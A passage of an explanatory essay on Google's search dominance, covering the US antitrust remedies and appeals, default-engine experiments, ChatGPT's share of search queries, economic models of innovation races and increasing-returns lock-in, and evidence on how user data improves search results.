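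Good evidence supports the part of this argument about users. Nearly all the Google users in the Active Choice group stayed with Google. In an older example, Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox in the United States in late 2014, then returned to Google in 2017. Yahoo gained searches from being the default, but most Firefox users kept using Google.

The government argues that a preinstalled default is one of the most important ways for a search engine to reach people, and that Google's control of defaults left rivals unable to compete effectively. Results from the Default Change group support this argument, since people who accepted a two-day change still made nearly half of their searches on Bing two months later. The economists estimate that in the US desktop market, Google has 98.7 percent of searches among Chrome users but only 22.4 percent among users of Microsoft's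 Edge, where Bing is the default. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the default, because people who strongly prefer Google may install Chrome for that reason.

Allcott and colleagues suggest why Google pays so much to be the default even if users prefer Google anyway. The default does little to stop people who want Bing from using it, but it keeps most people from trying Bing and learning that it's better than they think. Paying for the position also keeps a rival from buying it. In their model, Bing would have about half the desktop market if it were the default on every browser.

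Mehta had to decide whether the contracts could reasonably have contributed significantly to preserving Google's monopoly, not how large its share would have been without them. His ruling therefore leaves open the possibility that Google would have kept most of the market anyway. The economists' estimates suggest that it would have, at least on desktop and if the search engines' quality stayed as it is now.

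The government asked for drastic remedies, including a forced sale of Chrome. Mehta refused that request in September 2025. His final judgment, issued on 5 December 2025, will last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. It bans exclusive contracts and limits default agreements to one year, but Google may still pay to be the default. Google must also give competitors search results and some of its search data, including data on how users interact with its results. The economists' model predicts that sharing data would hardly change market shares, partly because they estimate it would improve Bing's results only slightly.

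Nobody can test that prediction yet. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to hand over any data, because a technical committee had yet to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify. In late October Mehta was worried about continuing delays in the preparations, according to *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026).

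Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling or, failing that, to keep its data from AI companies such as OpenAI. The Justice Department and the states want the court to make Mehta reconsider a ban on payments for defaults. They argue that he rejected the ban without first deciding whether competition could recover without it (MLex, 2026). The states say the present remedies leave Google "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

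A payment ban would probably reduce Google's share more than anything in the current judgment. But if Bing replaced Google as the default everywhere, the economists estimate that the average user would lose about $73 a year in value, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get round to switching back. Their alternative is to make Bing the default for two weeks and then ask people to choose, which would reduce Google's share by 15 percentage points with almost no loss to users. This would be awkward to carry out, since a browser would have to start everyone on an engine most of them don't want.

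### Are AI assistants taking searches from Google?

Microsoft has tried for more than fifteen years to make Bing match Google at web search. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions directly instead of listing pages, and they have gained users far faster than Bing ever did.

In early November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" was roughly one-fifth of Google's search volume. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) explains that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web for information. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Fry's remark and his statement that ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months.

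The claim is at least arithmetically plausible. NDTV Profit's *Are Users Moving Away From Google?* cites the company's figure of around five trillion Google searches a year. A fifth of that is one trillion, or about 16 questions a week for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. The participants in the search experiment averaged 11 searches a day on their computers alone.

Still, this is OpenAI's claim about its own product, and the company did not publish the underlying numbers. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, objects that OpenAI did not state its baseline for Google, and that Alphabet's earnings don't fit neatly with the idea that ChatGPT is catching up. A question to a chatbot may also replace several ordinary searches, or none if the person would never have typed it into Google.

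If OpenAI's figure is right, ChatGPT would add 18 searches to every 100 on conventional engines, about 90 of which are on Google. Google's share of the combined total would then be about 76 percent, which is much lower than 90 percent but still a very large lead. This rough estimate leaves out every other assistant. It also mixes two kinds of data, because StatCounter's 90 percent comes from visits that search engines send to websites and OpenAI's figure comes from questions.

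Webtekno's *Google’ı Tedirgin Edecek Rakam* reports that Google sends websites more than 86 percent of the visitors they receive through referrals, while ChatGPT sends about 1 percent. These figures understate how much people use ChatGPT, since they often get what they need from the answer and never click on a link. Publishers and advertisers may care more about visits, but the number of questions people ask each service is a better measure of where they look things up.

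An AI assistant can gain users without those people leaving Google. The web analytics firm Similarweb found that 95 percent of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*). Southern also describes research that found fewer searches and fewer clicks. Both findings can be true, because someone who used to make 100 Google searches a month and now makes 60 still counts as a Google user. A count of how many people have left Google would show this kind of decline late or not at all.

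Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the number of Google searches kept growing even as chatbots gained users. If so, chatbots may so far have taken more of the growth in people's questions than of Google's existing searches. In a Pew Research Center survey published in June 2026 and reported by NDTV Profit, 42 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot to search for information. ChatGPT was the most widely used chatbot, at 44 percent of adults, ahead of Google's Gemini at 24 percent.

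Defaults protect Google less well against AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. People can open ChatGPT's app without changing their browser's search engine, and hundreds of millions have now tried it, whereas most Google users had never given Bing a chance. Google has argued in its appeal that AI companies are doing so well that they don't need its data. OpenAI has also filed a brief in the case. In November, the technical committee told Mehta that Google could supply search results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", in which an AI system bases its answers on those results (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

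Some of the searches that Google's engine loses will go to Gemini, Google's own AI assistant. In June 2026, ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell below 50 percent for the first time. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) attributes this partly to people choosing Gemini.

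## How long should a lead last if discoveries are partly luck?

Google's lead in search quality shrank while its market lead lasted. The more the original advance depended on luck, the less surprising it is that the quality lead shrank, because past luck doesn't make a team more likely than its rivals to make the next discovery.

### Why a winning result flatters the winner

Suppose ten equally able teams each spend a year improving a search engine, and the quality of each team's work is a random draw from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). On average, the best of the ten results will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner came first by luck, which doesn't carry over, so the best forecast of its next result is the average. Statisticians call this expected drop regression to the mean, and it occurs even though the team is as able as before. Someone who saw only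 the first results might mistake the winner's luck for exceptional ability.

Now suppose the teams differ in ability, and half the variance in their results comes from lasting skill and half from luck. The best guess is then that half of the winner's distance above the mean was skill, so its next result should be about 0.77 standard deviations above the mean. In general:

expected next result = mean + r × (this result − mean)

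Here r is the share of the variance that comes from lasting skill. The forecast for the year after next is also 0.77, because next year's forecast already leaves out the luck, and the skill lasts.

The gap between the winner and the runner-up shrinks in the same way. With ten teams, the runner-up's result averages about 1.00 standard deviation above the mean, so the winner leads by about 0.54 standard deviations on average. If skill matters as much as luck, the winner's expected lead over the same team is half that the following year. It has about a 59 percent chance of beating that team again, but only about a 30 percent chance of finishing first again.

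A run of good results is better evidence of skill than a single one. If r is one half, a forecaster should count half of a team's distance from the mean as skill after one result, two-thirds of its average distance after two, and four-fifths after four.

### A race of random discoveries

A team keeps what it has discovered, even if its next idea is ordinary. PageRank still worked the year after Brin and Page invented it. So regression to the mean applies to the team's next improvement, but keeping the lead depends on whether a rival can make up the accumulated difference.

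A team's discovery rate is the average number of discoveries it makes in a year. Suppose the leader's rate is a, the follower's is b, and discoveries arrive at random, no matter how long a team has already waited. In any short period, each team's chance of a discovery is proportional to its rate. The chance that the leader makes the next one is therefore:

p = a / (a + b)

If the leader averages three discoveries a year and the follower two, p is 0.6.

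Each discovery moves a team forward one step, so the gap grows by one step with probability p and shrinks by one with probability 1 − p. Let q be the chance that the follower ever gets one step closer than it is now. It may do so immediately, by making the next discovery. If the leader makes that discovery instead, the follower has to gain two steps, one after the other, and its chance of gaining each is q. So:

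q = (1 − p) + p × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = (1 − p)/p. When p is more than one half, the leader pulls away on average, so the follower can't be certain of gaining a step, and the answer is (1 − p)/p. A follower that is k steps behind has to gain a step k times, which gives:

chance of ever drawing level = ((1 − p)/p)^k

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the follower's discovery rate divided by the leader's. If p is one half or less, the follower is certain to catch up eventually. The table shows the follower's chance of catching up for leads of different sizes.

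| Leader's chance of making the next discovery | 1 step behind | 3 steps behind | 6 steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

A three-step lead over an equally fast rival will eventually disappear. If the leader is about 22 percent faster, it has a 55 percent chance of making the next discovery, and its three-step lead has a 45 percent chance of lasting forever. Doubling the lead to six steps raises that chance to 70 percent, as does keeping the three-step lead but being 50 percent faster than the rival. A lasting edge in the rate of discovery can therefore matter as much as the size of the original advance.

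"Eventually" can mean a very long time, though. A follower that is three steps behind an equally good rival has an even chance of catching up within 19 discoveries by the two teams combined, but almost a one in four chance of still not having caught up after 100. If the teams together make four discoveries a year, 100 discoveries take 25 years, so a team could lead without interruption for that long while being no better than its rival.

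Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, applied this property of random processes to profits. In his model, competing firms start out the same and their costs drift at random, yet some stay more profitable for a long time. He concludes that persistent profits aren't necessarily strong evidence that a firm was better to begin with. People may still find them persuasive because they don't expect chance to produce long leads. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues more broadly that random variation can explain several patterns that researchers have attributed to systematic causes. Random variation can't explain every long lead, since Sutton found that some Japanese firms led for longer than his benchmark predicted.

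The race also leaves out copying, and a modest amount of it can cancel a large advantage in research. Suppose the leader makes three discoveries a year, and the follower makes two and copies one of the leader's. Both now advance three steps a year, so p falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the follower is certain to catch up eventually. If the follower copies two a year, it will close a three-step gap in about three years on average.

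Another assumption is that all discoveries are equally valuable. If a few are worth far more than the rest, a follower can overtake the leader by making one of them. And if each discovery adds less than the last, because the technology is approaching the best that users can notice, a leader can stay the same number of discoveries ahead while its lead in quality disappears.

### Who has more reason to innovate?

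So far the discovery rates have been fixed, but firms decide how much to spend on research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why a monopolist might spend less than an outsider. Suppose an invention would raise a monopolist's profit from $100 million a year to $130 million. The monopolist gains only $30 million a year, because the rest replaces profit it already had. An outside inventor who could charge a competitive industry for using the invention might collect the whole $130 million. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

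Arrow's comparison holds for small inventions too, but it assumes that nobody else can invent in the monopolist's market. Under that assumption, the monopolist loses nothing by not inventing. His proof also concerns inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the monopolist can have the stronger incentive when the invention is a new product. A better search engine is arguably closer to a new product than to a cheaper way of making an old one.

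In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist facing a rival. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes their model as an auction for a patent. Suppose that if the rival wins, the two firms will compete, and the monopolist will earn $40 million a year and the rival $60 million. The rival will pay up to $60 million a year for the patent. The monopolist will earn $130 million a year if it wins and $40 million if it loses, so it will pay up to $90 million. It outbids the rival and remains a monopolist. This happens whenever a monopoly earns more than two competing firms would earn together, which is usually true because competition lowers prices. The monopolist may even buy a patent it doesn't intend to use.

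The strategy becomes expensive if several patents would each let a rival into the market, because the monopolist has to win all of them. Vickers works out the cost when each patent covers a technology no better than the existing one. In a standard model of two identical firms that choose how much to produce, each earns 44 percent of what a monopolist would. Letting a rival in would therefore cost the monopolist 56 percent of its profit, while outbidding the rival costs 44 percent for each patent. Winning one patent is worthwhile, but winning two would cost 88 percent, which is more than the monopolist would lose by letting the rival in.

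Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, objected that a firm can't buy a discovery as it would an item at auction, because spending more on research only makes success more likely. In her model, the incumbent spends less on research than the challenger and is less likely to make the discovery.

The reason is clearest for an invention so good that whoever makes it takes the whole market. Both firms would gain the same prize, but the incumbent earns its old profits until one of them succeeds. Speeding up its research would end those profits sooner, while the challenger has no profits to lose. For a smaller improvement, the incumbent would also lose profits by having to compete with the challenger if the challenger succeeded first, so it may have the stronger incentive to do the research.

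Vickers thinks Reinganum found a real effect but that uncertainty only partly explains the disagreement. Gilbert and Newbery's auction is equivalent to a race where the monopolist commits to its spending before the rival responds, whereas Reinganum's firms choose their spending at the same time. Neither assumption is very realistic, because firms usually adjust their spending as they see how the race is going. The two arguments can also both be right about different discoveries. A leader may be more likely than its rival to make the next small improvement, but less likely to make the breakthrough that replaces its product.

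### When does a follower give up?

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies races that would be profitable for one firm but not for two. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on how long it has been doing research. If two firms keep going, the one that started slightly earlier will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is worthwhile even against a competitor. Its rival would still lose money by continuing, so the rival would have to drop out. Because the rival can foresee this, it drops out at the beginning and avoids spending money in the meantime. A head start of any size is therefore enough to keep the rival out, even if the rival would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery.

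This reasoning fails when a follower can get ahead. In a second model, firms have to make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final one. A less experienced firm may get lucky and make the preliminary discovery first, so it may have reason to stay in the race.

In a third model, firms see what their rivals are doing only after a delay. In each period a firm can take one step, or two steps for more than twice the cost. A follower two or more steps behind gives up, but one that is only a step behind may still try to catch the leader off guard.

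Suppose the patent is worth 100, and taking one step costs 5 while taking two at once costs 20. The leader needs one more step to finish and the follower needs two. If the follower knew the leader would go slowly, it would hurry and tie, which would give it an even chance of the patent. If it knew the leader would hurry, it would drop out, but then the leader would have no reason to hurry. Both firms therefore have to be unpredictable. The leader goes slowly 40 percent of the time and the follower drops out 70 percent of the time, which leaves the follower about a 6 percent chance of winning. This chance disappears as the delay in seeing each other's progress gets shorter. Secrecy can therefore help a follower, because the leader doesn't know when it needs to speed up.

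In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), whether a rival gives up depends on who is ahead, how much each firm values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. That model contains no luck. Harris and Vickers added it in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

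Vickers had solved a simple version in his thesis. He compares it to a tug-of-war, because a firm wins by getting a set number of steps ahead. The table shows each firm's effort, as a fraction of its effort when the firms are level, and the leader's resulting chance of taking the next step.

| Steps apart | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of taking the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
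| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 80% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 89% |

A follower that falls three steps behind has only about a 1 percent chance of ever drawing level (assuming a three-step lead isn't enough to win). In the earlier race, where the leader's chance of taking each step stayed at 60 percent, that chance was 30 percent. Progress also nearly stops, because the follower is so unlikely to catch up that neither firm has much reason to try. Together they make about 7 percent as much effort as they did when they were level. Vickers assumes that the firms don't mind how long they wait for the prize, which probably exaggerates how much a leader this far ahead would slow down.

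People don't seem to behave quite like this. In the laboratory, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* found that leaders invested no more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and that a wider gap did not bring the race close to a monopoly. The results gave only limited support to Harris and Vickers's theory. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* used data on professional teams to test whether leaders try harder after an early win or sabotage their rivals, and whether teams that are behind take more risks, as theory suggests. The data supported none of these predictions. Neither setting is much like an industry, but both results give reason to doubt that followers give up as readily as the models imply.

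A firm that loses one race can also enter the next. Vickers modelled two firms that compete for a series of patents, each for a better technology than the last. If the firms compete fiercely on price, the one with the better technology takes most of the profit, so it has the most to defend and wins every patent. If competition is gentler and each improvement is modest, the firm that is behind can have more to gain, and the lead keeps switching between the two. Web search may be closer to the fierce case. It is free to users, so price competition can't explain why one engine gets nearly all the searches, but a slightly better engine can win most users.

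### Was Google lucky or fast?

Google's discovery of how to rank pages by links looks partly like luck, because Li, Kleinberg and Google's founders arrived at versions of the idea within about two years of one another. When several teams are that close to the same idea, having the most useful version is only weak evidence that a team will make the next discovery. Google also had some luck with its competitors, since AltaVista kept changing owners when it most needed to improve its search engine.

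Google's next advances look more like the result of a high rate of discovery than of one lucky find. It combined links with other signals, learned to run its engine on cheap, unreliable machines and built a far larger index within two years. Several successes are better evidence of skill than one, but these weren't independent, because early success helped Google raise the money that paid for later work. A team that gains its lead by luck can use that kind of advantage to make further discoveries faster, and so appear more skilled than it is.

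Bing's later progress doesn't settle the question either. By 2013, Google won Ayres's test only narrowly. Microsoft may have been making discoveries as fast as Google by then. Or Google may still have been faster, but Microsoft could copy enough of its methods to keep up. Or Google may have stayed just as many discoveries ahead, but each one mattered less to users. Any of these would have shrunk Google's lead in quality.

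The models of incentives partly fit the history of web search. Yahoo gave up its own engine when it was far behind, as the models predict, but Microsoft kept going. Gilbert and Newbery's auction describes Google's payments for default positions better than it describes research, because a firm can buy a default by outbidding its rivals. If Google could make its results worse without losing much revenue, as its internal experiments suggested, it had less financial reason to make them better. The experiments are evidence about Google's incentives but don't show how fast its results actually improved.

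Even a complete history of search technology might not show whether Google was faster at making discoveries. Suppose a historian identified 20 important advances and credited Google with 12 and its nearest rival with 8. Two equally fast teams would produce a split at least that uneven by chance about half the time. The historian would need about 400 advances to distinguish a leader that makes 55 percent of discoveries from one that makes half of them.

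## When do increasing returns make a lead grow?

A firm can build a lasting lead over equally inventive rivals if each new user makes its product more attractive to the next one. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out a model of how this could happen. According to Arthur's website, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. The Economic Journal published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

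### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job, and nobody owns either. Buyers arrive one at a time, pick whichever is worth more to them, and keep it for good. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because engineers learn from its use.

Douglas Puffert, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, gives a numerical example. In the table, nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

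| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who prefer A | 10 + 0.1 × nA | 8 + 0.1 × nB |
| Buyers who prefer B | 8 + 0.1 × nA | 10 + 0.1 × nB |

While the two technologies are close, all buyers follow their own tastes. A's lead is therefore a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability with each purchase.

The walk ends when either side gets 21 buyers ahead. If that side is A, its extra popularity is worth 2.1 points to the next buyer, more than the 2 points by which some buyers naturally prefer B. Those buyers now choose A too, so A's lead can only grow. (At a lead of exactly 20, those buyers are indifferent, and this example assumes they follow their tastes.) The reverse happens if B gets 21 ahead. These two limits are called absorbing barriers because the walk can't leave once it reaches one.

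Suppose the first six buyers prefer A, A, B, A, B and A. A is then two buyers ahead, but that adds only 0.2 to its value, so tastes still decide what people buy. If A is x buyers ahead, its chance of winning is (21 + x)/42, so a lead of two gives it a 55 percent chance and a lead of ten would give it 74 percent. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, has formulas for these chances, though it swaps the two technologies in this simplest case.

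If the two sides start level, one of them reaches a barrier after 441 buyers on average. If it takes exactly 441, the winner has 231 buyers and the loser has 210. The contest is then over, though the winner has only 52 percent of the market.

Subsidizing the losing technology soon becomes impractical. When A first reaches its barrier, people who prefer B gain only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a small payment could win them back. After another hundred buyers, they gain 10.1, and the payment would have to exceed that.

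Arthur's assumption that tastes divide evenly gives luck as much influence as possible. If 51 percent of buyers naturally preferred A, it would win about 70 percent of the time, and if 55 percent did, it would win more than 98 percent of the time. Luck matters more when the feedback is stronger, because a few lucky sales can settle the contest before the more popular technology has time to show its advantage. If each earlier buyer added 0.5 to a technology's value instead of 0.1, a lead of five would settle the contest, and a technology that 55 percent of buyers preferred would lose about 27 percent of the time.

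### Does Google fit the model?

Arthur's example of Google against Yahoo and AltaVista fits his general idea better than this model. In 2000 AltaVista had far more users than Google. If popularity had made a search engine much more attractive, AltaVista's larger user base should have kept it ahead, but Google overtook it within months. Either the feedback from popularity was weak at the time, or Google's results were so much better that the feedback didn't matter.

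The model also assumes that people choose once. Web searchers can choose again with every search, and the experiment with Google and Bing users estimated the cost of switching at a fraction of a cent.

Arthur's model also assumes that no one owns the technologies. His 1983 paper excludes patentable methods and trade secrets, because their owners can set a price and try to influence the outcome. Google's ranking method was patentable and partly secret, and Google could pay to be the default search engine.

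Unlike a telephone network or a keyboard layout, a search engine also gives people no direct benefit when others use it. Any increasing returns have to come indirectly, for instance from advertising money that pays for improvements or from data that makes the results better. Both depend on how many people already use the engine, so they are more likely to explain how Google kept its lead than how it overtook AltaVista.

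### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Arthur's barriers are sharp because his model has only two kinds of buyer. If everyone's tastes differed, he wrote, there would be no barriers, and each technology's chance of winning the next buyer would change gradually with its lead. Urn models are a simple way to study this case.

Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the colours stand for firms and the balls for customers, each firm's chance of winning the next customer equals its current share of customers.

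After two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain three red balls and one blue, two of each, or one red and three blue. Every possible division remains equally likely however long the process continues. In any one run the shares settle, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills, but they can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. In a fifth of runs, one of the two firms ends up with more than 90 percent. A market share as large as Google's can therefore arise without especially strong feedback.

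If a firm's chance of winning the next customer equals its market share, a firm with 60 of the first 100 customers will, on average, keep a 60 percent share. Its lead will grow in number of customers but not in percentage points. For the lead in percentage points to grow, the firm's chance of winning the next customer has to rise faster than its share.

One formula covers all three possibilities. If a firm's share is s, its chance of winning the next customer is:

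chance = s^γ / (s^γ + (1 − s)^γ)

Here γ is the strength of the feedback, which is 1 in Pólya's urn. The table shows the leader's chance of winning the next customer for different values of γ.

| Leader's present share | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

When γ is less than 1, the leader's chance of winning each new customer is lower than its market share, and the two firms' shares gradually become equal. When γ is more than 1, one firm eventually takes nearly everything. If γ is 2 and each firm starts with one customer, the firm that wins the next customer has a 54 percent chance of winning every customer after that. All three columns show increasing returns, since a larger share always improves a firm's chances, but these returns make the leader's market lead grow only in the last column.

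Weak feedback can still produce a very large lead if one product is better. Suppose γ is 0.5, and people would choose the better product three times out of four if the two firms had equal shares. The better product's share will settle at 90 percent. If the rival product later becomes just as good, the shares will slowly move back towards 50 percent. With γ at 2, a firm that already had 90 percent would probably attract nearly all new customers even after its rival had matched it in quality. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the present share alone, so they have to measure the feedback itself.

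### Do more users make search results better?

The feedback loop that people most often claim exists in search relies on clicks. If many people who search for the same thing skip the first two results and click on the third, the engine can learn to move that result up. More users produce more clicks, which improve the results and may attract more users.

Google has far more of this data than its rivals. The market shares in Judge Mehta's ruling imply that in 2020 it handled about eight times as many US searches as all its rivals combined, and about nineteen times as many on mobile devices. But search results don't improve in proportion to the amount of data, and Google argues that extra data quickly becomes less useful.

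Researchers usually measure quality by the click-through rate, which is the share of searches that lead to a click, or in some studies to a click on the top result. Popular searches have higher click-through rates than rare ones, but that doesn't show that data improves results, because popular searches can also be easier to answer, as when someone types "facebook.com".

*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues) gets around this problem by following thousands of queries on two large engines from when they were new or rare until they were fairly popular. Over roughly the first thousand clicks, the click-through rate rose about 2 percentage points, from around 70 percent. About 98 percent of clicks went to pages the engines had already found, so the improvement came mainly from better ranking rather than new pages.

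An improvement of 2 or 3 points may matter more than it seems to. If a new engine could reach 60 percent without any data, He and colleagues point out, that improvement would be 20 to 30 percent of the gap between that engine and the established ones. But they also think a major improvement in the ranking algorithm could outweigh a larger rival's advantage in data. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in the question.

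Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to estimate what Google's data would be worth to Bing. They took 43,991 queries that Bing had not seen for a year and recorded every search for them over the following year. Clicks can change during that time because people's reasons for searching change. Someone who looks up a news story on the first day may want to read about it, while a later searcher may only want to check a date, which doesn't require a click. The economists therefore counted only the changes in clicks that came from changes in the top-ranked result.

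They estimate that with access to Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. They assume that extra searches affect clicks only by changing which results people see and in what order. They also apply a pattern found in new queries to popular ones, though few new queries ever become popular. And they leave out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches.

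Other estimates are similar. He et al. found a gain of about 2 percentage points as a query went from 300 to 1,900 searches, while the Bing estimate implies 1.5. Schäfer and Sapi (2023) studied Yahoo searches in *Complementarities in learning from data* and, according to Allcott and colleagues, found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 in the Bing estimate.

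Schäfer and Sapi also found that a search engine learns more from each additional user when it has more data on individual users. If so, estimates based only on the number of searches may understate the advantage of a firm that has both many users and a long history for each one.

Another study found no effect. Yahoo, Microsoft and other companies at one time cut how long they kept data on individuals, in some cases to 90 days. Chiou and Tucker found that this did not change how often people clicked, according to a summary in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024). This result can be reconciled with the others because deleting old records tests only how useful old data is, and an engine may need recent data from many people much more than it needs last year's.

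Better results strengthen Google's position only if users respond to them. In the experiment with Bing, spoiled results reduced clicks by 15 points but reduced Bing's later share by only about 3.4 points. At the same ratio, the extra 1.3 points of clicks from Google's data would correspond to about 0.3 points of market share, or about 0.8 at the upper end of the experiment's margin of error.

That calculation is crude, but the economists' full model gives a similar result. In that model, data feedback adds only about 1 percent to the effect of any change in market share. If a new policy moved ten percentage points of the market to Bing, the extra data would bring Bing roughly another tenth of a point. That feedback is much too weak to give one engine the whole market.

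The experiment covered only a few months, however. Users may respond more to a difference in quality that lasts for years, as they seem to have done when they left AltaVista for Google.

### Why rare searches matter more

A search engine that already has a million clicks for "weather" gains little from another thousand, but for a search made only three times, the next few clicks may change which page comes first. A small engine could therefore be as good as Google on common searches and much worse on unusual ones.

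Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested this with Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same searches with different amounts of user data and kept everything else the same, including its algorithm and web index. The economists also collected Google's and Bing's results for those searches. Assessors then rated the results without knowing which engine they came from.

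More data improved Cliqz's results substantially for rare searches but hardly at all for popular ones. Cliqz was about as good as Google on popular searches. On rare searches, which made up 74 percent of the traffic in the study, Google's results were only slightly worse than on popular ones, while Cliqz's were much worse.

Other studies put the share of rare searches much lower. Allcott and colleagues found that about 39 percent of Bing searches were for queries entered fewer than 100 times in a year. They thought more data would significantly improve the results for perhaps half of all distinct queries, but these made up only about 15 percent of searches. The studies define rare searches differently, and the share also depends on the size of the engine. A query that Google receives a thousand times might reach an engine a hundredth of its size only ten times.

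The Bing and Cliqz studies differ on how much more data helps with popular searches. On the curve Allcott and colleagues fitted to the Bing data, each doubling of the data improves the click-through rate by about the same amount, whether from 10 searches to 20 or from 5,000 to 10,000, so an engine with eight times as much data would have much the same advantage on rare and popular searches. Klein and colleagues, who used Cliqz, found that more data barely helped with popular ones. Their result is probably more reliable for popular searches, because they tested those directly.

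A search engine can also answer a query it has never seen by using what it learned from similar ones. He and colleagues give the example of "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant". Both engines in their study returned excellent results the first time anyone apparently searched for it, because they had already learned about Pasadena, restaurants and Ethiopian food from other searches. By grouping queries that led people to similar pages, the researchers reduced 1.1 billion distinct queries to about 118 million intentions. This makes rare searches less of a problem for small engines, but a larger engine can find more connections between queries.

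Small engines can also partly catch up by gathering their own data. Lei and colleagues studied a Chinese company that supplemented its own autocomplete suggestions with those of a leading search engine. In a 108-day experiment with more than two million users, some saw only the company's own suggestions. Their clicks on suggestions fell by 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks but by only about 4 percent in the last few. The company's system improved as it collected more data, and the researchers think relying on the leader's suggestions had slowed that improvement. Autocomplete is easier than ranking the whole web, so a small search engine might take much longer to close the same proportion of the gap in ranking.

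A lead in user data might discourage rivals from investing, even if the data's direct effect is modest. Klein and colleagues, who include Jens Prüfer, describe a model he developed with Christoph Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. Even if a smaller firm has better technology, the leader can quickly copy any better product it introduces, and at lower cost. Investors foresee this and don't fund the smaller firm, so the leader also has less need to innovate. Microsoft's long investment in Bing doesn't fit this prediction well, though Microsoft, unlike a start-up, could fund it from its other businesses.

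Nearly all the data in these studies predates the wide use of AI assistants. An assistant built on a language model may be able to interpret an unusual question without data on what other people clicked. If so, click data from rare searches could become less of an advantage.

### Is lock-in ever harmful?

Arthur also used his model to argue that a market can settle on the worse technology. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer, and its value rises by 0.1 with each purchase. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, so nobody chooses B. But if 100 people buy, A gives them a total value of 1,495, while B would have given them 1,885.

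Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, object that a firm that owned B could profit by preventing this. It could pay early buyers to choose B, then raise the price later. In this example, the first buyer would need a payment of a little more than 6, the second a little more than 5.7, and so on, until 20 people had B and it could compete without help. The payments would total about 63, while B's advantage over A is worth 390. Buyers might not need paying if they could foresee how many others would follow. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that the example works only because B starts worse and improves faster. If both products gained equally from having more users, the one that was better at the start would stay better.

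They doubt that markets often stay with an inferior product when people know of a better one and switching would be worthwhile, and they conclude that such cases are "rare or nonexistent". They do not deny that history has lasting effects, or that people regret choices they had no way of knowing were wrong.

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with it, even though a layout August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that most of the evidence for its speed advantage came from Dvorak himself, including a US Navy study he had supervised. Puffert reports that other studies they cite put the advantage at no more than 2 to 6 percent.

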